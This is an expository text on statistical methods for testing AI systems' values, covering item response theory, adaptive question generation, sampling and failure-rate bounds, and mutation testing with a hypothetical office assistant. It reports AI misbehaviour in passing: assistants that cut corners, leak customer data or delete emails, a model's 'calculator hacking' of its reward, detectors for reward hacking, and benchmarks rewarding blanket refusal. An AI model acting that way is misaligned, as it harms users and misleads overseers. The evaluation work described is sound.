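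The survey by Ling and colleagues finds no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark. The number of questions needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect, and a subset that preserves the overall ranking may still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Methods based on past results assume that new models will fail on the same questions as old ones. If the new models are much better, the advantage of these methods may shrink, and random sampling can remain competitive.

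Li and colleagues' results on HellaSwag show how much a curated subset can lose. Two earlier projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, publish shortened benchmarks. The last column shows how well each method recovers the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Questions | Error in θ | Error in percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 points |
| Random | 100 | 0.240 | 2.4 points |
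| tinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.198 | 1.9 points |
| metabench, first version | 93 | 0.514 | 5.0 points |
| metabench, second version | 58 | 1.570 | 11.5 points |

For a tester who only wants the percentage correct, 100 random questions were nearly as good as the best methods and needed no calibration. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the random questions were slightly better than ATLAS. Both versions of metabench did much worse than random questions on HellaSwag, although the first version was the most accurate method on TruthfulQA.

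Grouping questions by past results is riskier for a value test. Suppose all the earlier office assistants had values A or B. Both kinds answer Q1 and Q4 correctly, so the method would group Q1, the trivial question about the cheaper quote, with Q4, the question about customers' addresses. Q2, Q3 and Q5, which A passes and B fails, would form the other group. If the tester keeps Q1 and Q2 as anchors, assistants with values C or D would get full marks, because the only questions they would fail have been dropped.

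### GETA: new questions at the model's limit

A fixed bank may contain nothing hard enough for the latest models, and its questions can leak into their training data. GETA, the method in *Raising the Bar*, writes new questions during the test. The final version appeared in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. GETA has three parts:

- A *value estimator* takes a model's answers and gives its position θ, which the paper calls value conformity.
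- An *item parameter estimator* takes all the models' answers to a question and gives its difficulty and discrimination.
- An *item generator*, based on Llama 3 8B, writes questions with a requested difficulty and discrimination.

The researchers first trained all three together on 15,000 existing questions from 12 datasets, divided equally between social bias, ethics and toxicity. They then tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 2, in ten rounds. Each round works as follows:

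1. Set the target difficulty to each model's current θ and choose a high discrimination, since that combination gives the most information.
2. Have the generator write 100 questions near that target for each model.
3. Put the questions to all eight models and estimate the difficulty that each question turned out to have.
4. Use the ten questions closest to the target to update the model's θ.
5. Save the questions that missed the target by more than 0.5, and retrain the generator on them once there are enough. It can then learn to write questions harder than any in the original data.

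The paper reports that about 150 questions are enough, but this counts only the questions used to score a model. With 100 new questions per model in each of ten rounds, eight models require 8,000 questions, and having all eight answer every question produces at least 64,000 answers.

GETA's rankings sometimes reversed those of the original datasets. On social bias, Llama 2 7B came last of the eight models in the ordinary test and first in GETA's. The researchers compared it with the larger Llama 2 70B and found bias in 40% of the smaller model's responses and 81% of the larger one's. They suggest that the larger model may follow instructions too closely, since it picks an option even when both are biased. If so, the score partly measures whether a model refuses to choose between two biased options.

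To assess validity, the researchers correlated GETA's scores with public safety leaderboards, with results on unseen questions like those in the training data, and with results on questions of a different kind. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1. Under the usual rescaling, 0.5 means no relationship, and GETA's 0.89 for leaderboards corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.78.

| Version | Leaderboards | Similar questions | Different questions |
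|---|---|---|---|
| GETA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Fixed questions instead of the generator | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Standard statistical fitting instead of GETA's | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both replaced | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The table suggests that the generator, GETA's main novelty, contributes little. Replacing it with fixed questions lowers the overall result by only about 2% and improves agreement with results on different kinds of questions. Most of the improvement over ordinary adaptive testing comes from how GETA estimates difficulties and positions. With only eight models, small differences in these correlations may be due to chance.

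GETA also can't show whether a model is aligned. It rescales its scores so that the worst of the eight models gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a model can score 1 without meeting any fixed standard. By design, it uses questions that each model should fail about half the time, while a verification test needs questions that an aligned system reliably passes.

Another concern is that some questions may not measure values. In one example, GPT-3.5 reads that a masked man "did not care who he was killing" and has to name the virtue or vice. This tests whether a model can name a vice, which a model with bad values could do equally well. GPT-3.5 answers "malevolent" once and "vice" three times, and its estimated position falls from 1.41 to 0.81, though other questions in the same round may explain the fall.

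### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibration requires many models to answer every question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, train a model to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. The method is "amortised" because this training happens once, after which a tester can estimate the difficulty of new questions without asking any model to answer them. Across 22 datasets and 172 language models, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as measured ones.

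They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write questions of a requested difficulty. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward is

−|predicted difficulty − requested difficulty|

The generator writes 64 questions each time and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. On test data, the predicted difficulty differed from the target by about 0.15 on average. Because this error is based on predicted difficulty, a question can match its target and still be much easier or harder for real models.

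Adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability. The experiment used 200 simulated test-takers whose answers followed the formula exactly, so the reduction may be smaller for real test-takers.

Truong and colleagues ran the check most relevant to values on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They generated 1,000 new questions with each of two models and gave them to 35 language models, with GPT-4 judging the answers. For the eight models kept out of calibration, positions based on the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with positions based on the originals. The new questions therefore measure something similar to the originals, but this agreement doesn't show that either set measures values.

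### Whether values lie on one scale

Item response theory with a single θ suits capabilities if a model that solves hard questions can usually solve easy ones too. *Zipbench* (2026) reports this pattern on four capability benchmarks, where one ordering of the questions by difficulty fitted all 20 language models tested. The pattern can fail even for knowledge. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) gives the example of a history question that is harder than a science question. On a single scale, anyone who can answer the history question should also be able to answer the science question, but a historian might not.

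The office assistants can't be placed on one scale either. B usually fails Q2 and passes Q4, so its position must be below the difficulty of Q2 and above that of Q4, which makes Q2 the harder question. D usually passes Q2 and fails Q4, so Q4 must be harder. No values of a and b satisfy both conditions if a is positive. An adaptive test that uses one scale anyway may skip Q2 as too easy after B passes Q4, and so miss B's habit of cutting corners.

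Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same problem in real data. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in their models' positions on eight safety benchmarks, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that scored well on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a third, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind.

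Defenders can reply that item response theory allows several scales. θ then becomes a list of positions, and a question can depend on each of them to a different degree:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Two scales are enough for the original four assistants:

| | Resists shortcuts and pressure, θ₁ | Protects third parties, θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 |

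A model passes Q2 if its θ₁ is above 0.5, Q3 if its θ₁ is above 0.85, Q4 if its θ₂ is above 0.5, and Q5 if its total is above 1.5. These four rules reproduce every right and wrong answer in the original table.

This reply is convincing when the tester knows which scales matter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a separate 25-question test for each of their three factors. All three tests estimated the models' positions better than random questions did, although the improvement for contextual harm was tiny. When they used the same number of questions in a single test covering all eight benchmarks, the correlation with the full TruthfulQA ranking fell from 0.73 to 0.60. But testers can find a scale in the data only if the earlier models differ on it. If those models all had values A or B, they would all score 1 on θ₂, and the analysis would give no reason to add a second scale.

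### What makes a value question difficult

In a fitted model, a question's difficulty parameter is high if many earlier test-takers failed it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that such parameters depend on who took the test. Q2 would look hard and Q4 easy if nine in ten earlier assistants resembled B, and the reverse if nine in ten resembled D.

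Difficulty may also reflect capability. Truong and colleagues found that a single ability score per model explained answers fairly well across all their datasets, including the safety ones, and that they could predict this score from the computing power used in pretraining. They suggest that the score may measure how closely a model matches its training text. If so, a model might fail a value question because the question is unfamiliar, and a larger version might pass it without any change in values.

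Discrimination raises a different problem for tests of values, because it weights questions without regard to how harmful a failure is. In the two-parameter model, the estimate of θ depends on the sum of the discrimination values (a) of the questions that a language model gets right. *Position* (2025) notes that two language models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different estimates. In Li and colleagues' data, two that both scored 83.3% on one benchmark received estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. Similarly, an invoice question with a = 2 would count twice as much as a question about leaking patients' records with a = 1.

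Difficulty does have a clear meaning for a single trade-off. A tester could ask whether the assistant would accept a delay of ten minutes, an hour or a day to protect the same customers' addresses. Longer delays are harder to accept, and θ is the longest delay the assistant will usually accept. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also cite *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) as an example of using item response theory to measure *propensities*, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. For some propensities, such as caution, too little and too much are both bad, so the tester should set a minimum and a maximum.

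### Calibrating with too few models

Exams for people are often calibrated on thousands of test-takers, while studies of language models have far fewer test-takers and many more questions. To see how this affects the results, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the known model abilities and question parameters. The classical methods can become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones can give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve.

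GETA combines a fast estimation method with only eight models. Two of its developers, Han Jiang and Ziang Xiao, also worked on the simulation study. *Raising the Bar* repeats the social bias test with six models and then four to check the effect of using fewer. GETA's rescaled correlation with leaderboards was 0.95 with eight models, 0.79 with six and 0.88 with four. It was higher than the rival methods' correlations each time, but a correlation across four models is weak evidence.

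A better remedy is to use prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards the average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half. Adding the priors raised this to 68%. About a third of the chosen questions' apparent discrimination was therefore still noise, and choosing questions this way will always favour those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance during calibration.

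Calibration can also go out of date. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split. An error of this size is tolerable for ranking models by capability, but outdated calibration is a greater concern when testing values, because a change in training methods could give new models a flaw that no earlier model had.

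### When the format changes the answer

If a model's answers depend on a question's format, difficulties measured in one format may not apply in another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines 37 language models that simulated people answering questionnaires. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales meant to measure different things were too strongly related to count as distinct. One cause was that a model would give the same rating, such as 4, to positive statements with similar wording. The study did not measure the models' own values, but a value questionnaire could have the same problem.

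A model's *stated preferences*, which it gives when asked to compare values in the abstract, can also differ from its *revealed preferences*, which show in its choices in specific situations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models. They asked each model which value mattered more in pairs drawn from a list of 16, including truthfulness and privacy. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas, ranked the values by how often they won, and correlated the two rankings.

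The result depended heavily on whether a model could answer "equal preference" or "depends":

- **Forced choices in both parts.** The correlation varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2.
- **Neutral answers allowed only for stated preferences.** The correlation rose for most models, and to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers excluded neutral answers from the rankings, which left only the comparisons where a model had a clear preference.
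- **Neutral answers allowed in both parts.** The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that the remaining choices said little.

When the format allowed neutral answers, each model gave them in between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. A forced choice turns these into apparent preferences, and item response theory would then assign the model a precise position on a scale where it may not have one. A tester can treat neutral answers as a separate outcome, since some versions of the theory allow more than two outcomes. Calibration should use the same format as the final test, preferably choices of action in realistic situations.

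Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made many others less consistent, including all the Claude models. They cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Testers who create candidates by instructing copies of a model should therefore keep the rankings short.

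## Balancing informative questions against coverage

The methods so far pick situations where known candidates differ, but a fault that nobody foresaw may appear in other situations. None of the office questions involves old emails, so an assistant that deletes any email it thinks unimportant could get them all right. More questions like Q5 would make the verdict on A, B, C and D more reliable, but they wouldn't help find this fault.

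Choosing questions for disagreement also distorts failure rates. At least one of the five OpenAI models fell short of the rules in 23.9% of Zhang and colleagues' random scenarios, but in 82.1% of the scenarios chosen because the five models disagreed. Neither figure measures how often the models fail in ordinary use, because every scenario forces a conflict of values and most real requests don't.

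In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that hand-picked prompts poorly predicted a model's behaviour in use. They compared two ways of forecasting a new model's misbehaviour. One uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample correctly predicted a rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with a near-chance 54% for the challenging prompts.

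For the latest model, random sampling did worse in nine of the 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward that the developers hadn't intended, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They still want adversarial tests for situations too rare to appear in a sample.

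### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of the situations it meets in use. If the tester draws n of them at random and independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

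| Random trials without a failure | Exact 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small drug trials. The cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. Because that rate is so high, seven patients are enough to test a protective treatment. If all seven take it with cisplatin and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the treatment brings the rate below 31%.

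A test can allow a few failures, but it then needs more episodes. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers reinforcement-learning agents, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The tester must count every failure. Restarting after each one until 45 episodes in a row succeed proves nothing, because almost any system will eventually manage that.

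Brown and colleagues' six-question driving test classified every candidate reward correctly, whereas an agent that passed six random questions could still have a failure rate of up to 39%. The chosen six achieved more because Brown and colleagues assume that the agent acts on a weighted sum of features it shares with the tester. The answers narrow down the weights, which also determine how the agent would answer other questions. Without that assumption, each answer is evidence about only one question, and even the 39% limit would not apply because the six were not chosen at random. Brown and colleagues also distinguish verification from *policy evaluation*, which estimates how much reward an agent would earn by the tester's values and usually takes far more data.

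Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts chosen and random questions on one scale. If an unsafe system fails a question with probability q₁ and an acceptable one with probability q₀, then n clean answers multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one clean answer cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, which are closer to those of an ordinary benchmark for a rare harm, the same cut takes about 4,400 clean answers. If both systems fail 90% of the time, a clean answer doesn't change the odds, even though the question often produces failures.

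However, q₁ depends on which unsafe system the tester is testing for. Q5 has a high q₁ for B, C and D. For the assistant that deletes emails, q₁ equals q₀, so adding more questions like Q5 will not help detect it.

### Quotas and severity weights

The simplest way to broaden a test's coverage is to divide situations into groups, called *strata*, and set a minimum number of questions for each. The office might have groups for invoices, customer data, payments and letters. If group h makes up a share W_h of real use, and the assistant fails a share p_h of the questions drawn at random from it, the estimated overall failure rate is the sum of W_h × p_h. Because this sum weights each group by its share of real use, the test doesn't have to include the groups in their real proportions.

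Quotas are especially useful for rare groups. Suppose requests to transfer money make up one task in 1,000. If the assistant handles 20 randomly chosen transfer requests correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate within the group is 13.9%, so failed transfers can affect at most 0.0139% of all tasks. A tester who sampled from all tasks would need about 21,500 tests without a failure to reach the same 0.0139% limit. The saving depends on knowing that the group exists and how common it is.

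A failed transfer may also do much more damage than a wrong invoice total. The tester can therefore divide questions in proportion to frequency times severity. Suppose transfers make up 0.1% of tasks and invoices 20%, and a failed transfer does 500 times as much damage as a wrong invoice total. The priorities are then 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 for transfers and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for invoices, so 50 out of 70 questions would go to transfers.

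Severity affects the amount of evidence needed as well as the division of questions. Suppose a system's harm rate is either p₁, which is unsafe, or p₀, which is acceptable, and the two start out equally likely. If releasing an unsafe system costs k times as much as holding back an acceptable one, the tester should release it only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 in k. By Kaur's formula, that takes about

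n = ln k/(p₁ − p₀)

random questions without a failure. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 460 when k is 10 and about 1,380 when k is 1,000. Making the mistake a hundred times as costly only triples the test, but making both rates ten times lower makes it ten times as long.

Random benchmarks therefore have too little statistical power when a harm is rare and grave. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 answers, even 100,000 clean answers can't halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high. For such harms, Kaur favors relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. If test designers can describe the dangerous situations in advance, one way to address the problem is to set a quota of questions about them.

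### Spreading questions out

Quotas need labelled groups. A tester who has only a large pool of questions can use distances between them instead, and give each question q the score

information gain of q + λ × distance from q to the nearest question already chosen

Suppose one question provides 0.9 bits at a distance of 0.1 from a question already in the suite, and another provides 0.6 bits at a distance of 0.8. The second scores higher once λ, the weight on distance, exceeds 0.43. A very small λ selects near-duplicates, and a very large one selects odd questions. Bits and distances have no common unit, so the tester has to try several values of λ and read the resulting suites.

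*K-centre selection* drops the information term. It chooses k questions to minimise the largest distance from any question in the pool to the nearest chosen one. Finding the best set is hard in general, but a greedy method keeps this distance within twice the smallest possible value. It starts with any question and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen.

For example, suppose six versions of a question differ only in the owner's deadline, which is 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 or 12 days away, and the tester can afford three:

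1. Start with the deadline of 0 days.
2. Add 12 days, which is the farthest away.
3. The remaining four, 1, 2, 6 and 7, are now 1, 2, 6 and 5 days from the nearest chosen question. Add 6.

Every deadline is then within two days of a chosen one. Choosing 1, 6 and 12 would have brought them all within one day, so this is the greedy method's worst case.

To combine the two aims, Zhang and colleagues weighted each scenario's distance by how much models disagreed about it. If models disagreed twice as much about the seven-day version as about the six-day one, it would score 5 × 2 = 10 against 6 in step 3, and the tester would add it instead. The researchers preferred k-centre selection to the alternatives because it keeps scenarios unlike all the others. Such scenarios can reveal unforeseen faults, although some in any generated pool will be odd only because they are badly written.

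The method depends on how well distances between embeddings reflect differences in what the questions test, and Ling and colleagues warn that questions with very different embeddings may still test similar abilities. The method also ignores how often each kind of task occurs, so one chosen question may represent a thousand ordinary tasks while another represents a single unusual one. An unweighted average of the results therefore can't serve as a failure rate.

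### Recovering a failure rate from a selective sample

A tester can still estimate the failure rate after oversampling some situations, as long as they know by how much. *Importance weighting* multiplies each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the chance of situation x in real use and Q(x) is its chance in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), with f = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise

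Suppose 5% of the office's tasks involve customers' data, and the tester draws half of the test's 100 questions from that group. A failure on customers' data then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a failure on any other task has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the assistant fails ten of the data questions and none of the others, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 10 × 0.1/100 = 1%. One additional failure on another task would raise the estimate to 2.9%.

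That sensitivity to single answers is the drawback of selective sampling. The table compares standard errors for 100 questions when the assistant fails 20% of data tasks.

| Failure rate on other tasks | Overall rate | Standard error, random sample | Standard error, half from data tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 2% | 2.9% | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |

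Targeting helps a lot if the tester is right about where the failures are, but it is worse than no targeting if many of them are elsewhere.

*Neyman allocation* minimises the standard error by giving each group a number of questions proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). In the middle row of the table, this puts only 23 of the 100 questions on customers' data and lowers the standard error to 0.9 points. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so it has to be estimated. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a way to do this without training another model, and reports results close to what an allocation using the true values achieves.

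Splitting the test budget between targeted cases and random draws from real use limits the damage from a bad guess about which cases to target. If half the draws are random, the probability of testing a situation, Q(x), is at least half its probability in real use, P(x), so no weight P(x)/Q(x) exceeds 2. If a tenth are random, no weight exceeds 10. With no random draws, the tester may give some situations no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for the failures missed there.

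*Active testing* applies the same idea to individual questions. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict how badly the system will do on each question in a pool. The tester draws questions with probabilities proportional to those predictions, has people judge the answers, and averages the results with corrective weights. For the m-th of M questions from a pool of N, drawn with probability q, the weight is

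v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

When a tester draws 50 questions from a pool of 1,000, the first question drawn gets a weight of 0.24 if it was five times as likely as average to be drawn, and 4.8 if it was a fifth as likely. If the tester judges the whole pool, every weight is 1, because there is nothing left to correct for.

With a perfect surrogate, one question would give the exact average error, because a question's error times its weight would be the same for every question. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this by using the true errors in place of predictions. They also found that unweighted estimates clearly overstated the error.

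They also found that choosing questions by information gain worked worse for estimating a failure rate than choosing those with the least predictable answers. Selecting by information gain avoids questions whose answers stay noisy whatever the tester learns. That is sensible for identifying values, but a failure rate has to include random slips too.

The original method retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which is too slow for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead give the surrogate a few examples in its prompt and do not retrain it afterwards. The surrogate can be much smaller than the system under test. On four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would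 need roughly 47% more labels to match that. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the hundredfold reductions that verification can achieve.

In one case, active testing did badly because the dataset contained incorrect labels. When a 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for a model of the same size, the method kept picking film reviews on which the model confidently disagreed with the label. Of the 45 reviews with the largest errors, 75% were mislabeled. Value questions are more open to dispute than film reviews, so testers who use this method should have several people check the failures that affect the estimate most.

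Adding an automated judge can make the estimate more precise without more human labels. Suppose the judge faults 4% of the answers in the whole pool, and on the weighted sample that people also labeled, its rate is one percentage point higher than theirs. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 3%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines this correction with active testing and derives confidence intervals that become accurate as the sample grows.

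### Failures too rare to sample

To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that, a tester needs about ten million random answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found a shortcut for cases where the failures are clustered. They took nine mathematical word problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. Their method works as follows:

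1. Try random versions and collect the failures.
2. Make the names and numbers that appear in those failures more likely in the next batch.
3. Repeat for ten batches, then mix in some uniform sampling so that no weight gets too large.
4. Estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

In most cases, this cut the number of answers needed for a given precision by more than half, and in the best case by a factor of 156. It did not reduce the number when failures were common and scattered.

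The largest saving, a factor of 156, depended on counting a failure only when most of 16 answers to the same question were wrong. With four answers instead of 16, the saving fell to a factor of 1.06. A majority vote removes random slips and leaves systematic mistakes, which are easier to find. That may suit arithmetic, but if an assistant leaks a customer file one time in 16, a majority vote would hide every leak.

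A value tester could apply the same method to a template of Q5 that varies the sender, file, deadline and wording. This would find the combinations that trigger failures, but only within that template.

Some failures are rare because a model generates its answers randomly, so the same prompt produces a harmful answer only once in many thousands of runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start generating many answers and periodically shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the harmful output, judging by the model's internal activity. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) instead searches for inputs that make a given output more likely.

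With all these methods, the tester needs to know what failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure the tester has never seen. The idea goes back to the Good-Turing estimate, a 1953 method for counting species. If 100 sessions include four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 4%. Li and colleagues add an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

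In an experiment with real sessions of coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The number was high partly because the researchers divided the failures from about 1,000 sessions that had gone badly into 538 kinds, and broader categories would lower it. Using a cheap, imperfect judge for most sessions cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also treats all failures as equally serious. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if a sufficiently rare event can do unlimited damage.

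### A hundred questions for the office assistant

Suppose the mail-order company can pay people to judge 100 answers. A reasonable division would be:

| Questions | How the tester picks them | If there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Five for each of the six pairs of concerns | The assistant very probably ranks the concerns as A does |
| 20 | At random from requests to transfer money | Under 13.9% of transfers go wrong |
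| 10 | By k-centre selection from old tasks, to be as far as possible from the questions above | No sign of trouble in unusual tasks |
| 40 | At random from all tasks | Under 7.2% of tasks go wrong |

For the first group, the tester can score each pair by the majority of its five answers. If slips are independent and affect 5% of answers, an aligned assistant fails at least one of the six pairs only 0.7% of the time, and an assistant that reverses a pair passes that pair 0.1% of the time.

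Each group catches faults that the other can miss. B fails about 3% of the office's real tasks, so 40 random tasks would miss it about 30% of the time, but the first group would almost certainly catch it. The assistant that deletes emails would pass the first group, but if its fault affects 5% of tasks, the 40 random tasks have an 87% chance of exposing it. Using random tasks for all 100 questions would raise that chance to 99.4% and lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 7.2% to 3.0%, but D would then pass 13% of the time.

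This division should depend most on how much the tester trusts the list of candidates. A developer who trained the assistant on those four concerns, and has seen earlier versions go wrong only by misranking them, could move 20 of the random questions to the first group. A company that bought the assistant from a developer it doesn't know should instead move questions from the first group to the random one.

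How heavily the system is used also matters. If the office handles 50 tasks a day, a 7.2% limit still allows three or four failures daily, which a person might catch. For a product with a million users, that limit is too loose to be useful. The tester would want a program to mark thousands of random tasks, and would use the human judgements to correct the program's errors. If transfers are large enough to ruin the company, the tester could raise their quota from 20 to 60, which lowers the limit on their failure rate from 13.9% to 4.9%.

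With a larger budget, most of the extra questions should be random. On Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks, a fixed set of informative questions estimated overall scores better than random questions did in tests of 10 to 50 questions, but worse in longer tests. Testing the six pairs of concerns doesn't take 300 questions, while each random task the assistant gets right further lowers the limit on unforeseen failures.

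## Checking that the suite separates good systems from bad ones

The hundred questions for the office assistant should catch B almost every time, but that is a calculation from assumed rankings and an assumed rate of slips. Before relying on the suite, the tester should run it on systems whose values they already know:

1. Collect misaligned and aligned systems that played no part in choosing or writing the questions.
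2. Confirm, by some means other than the suite, that each system has the values on its label.
3. Fix the pass rule, run the suite, and count the misaligned systems that pass and the aligned systems that fail.
4. Put a confidence limit on each rate.
5. Remove questions one at a time and see which verdicts change.
6. If this leads to a shorter suite, measure its error rates on fresh systems.

Even if none of 50 misaligned systems passes, the 95% upper limit on the false-pass rate is 5.8%. If two pass, it is 12.1%. These limits hold only if the 50 are independent draws from the misaligned systems the tester worries about. Fifty copies of one model with slightly different instructions may provide little more evidence than a single system. If only ten of the 50 resemble D and none passes, the upper limit for systems like D is 25.9%.

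The labels in step 2 need their own evidence. Brown and colleagues' driving pilot, which had 72% accuracy, relied on the researchers' impression of a single trajectory. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built detectors for agents that exploit flaws in their reward, and used a stricter standard in which three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. On those episodes, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the exploits. For another 13,091 episodes, the researchers used agreement among the detectors as the label. They reported no accuracy figures for these episodes because they would have been testing the detectors against the detectors' own output.

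Training a system to have a chosen value can also change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and tested them on 11,188 scenarios that set two values against each other. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The best measures based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. A tester who trains a copy of A to put speed first should therefore check all of its other priorities before labelling the result B.

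For step 5, suppose the suite is Q2, Q3 and Q4 and the validation systems are like A, B, C and D. Without Q4, D passes, so Q4 has to stay. Removing Q2 or Q3 alone changes no verdict, but B passes if both are removed. The tester should therefore delete one question, then recheck the others. A question whose removal changes no verdict may still be the only one that would catch a fault absent from the validation systems, so a small collection of systems doesn't justify removing many questions.

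### Mutation testing

Software engineers check their tests by breaking the program on purpose. They make many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills. *Ockhamareto* (2026) cites evidence that suites with higher scores find more real faults.

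For a value suite, the seven wrong candidates made by moving one of A's four concerns to the top or deleting one can serve as mutants:

| Change to A | Questions the mutant gets wrong, out of Q1 to Q6 |
|---|---|
| Speed first (B) | Q2, Q3, Q5 |
| Approval first (C) | Q3, Q4, Q5 |
| Harm to third parties first (E) | Q6 |
| Harm to third parties deleted (D) | Q4, Q5 |
| Accuracy deleted | Q2, Q3, Q6 |
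| Approval deleted | none |
| Speed deleted | none |

Q5 alone kills three of the seven mutants (43%), and Q5 and Q6 together kill five (71%). One of the two survivors remains because no question sets the owner's approval against speed with everything else equal. The tester could add a question where the owner prefers a layout that takes ten minutes longer. The other survivor, the assistant with no interest in speed, differs from A only when two options are otherwise equal, so the tester may decide that this difference is harmless and drop the mutant.

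Near-identical mutants inflate the score. If the tester adds 93 more versions of B with slightly different instructions, Q5 alone kills 96 of the 100 mutants but still misses the same four faults.

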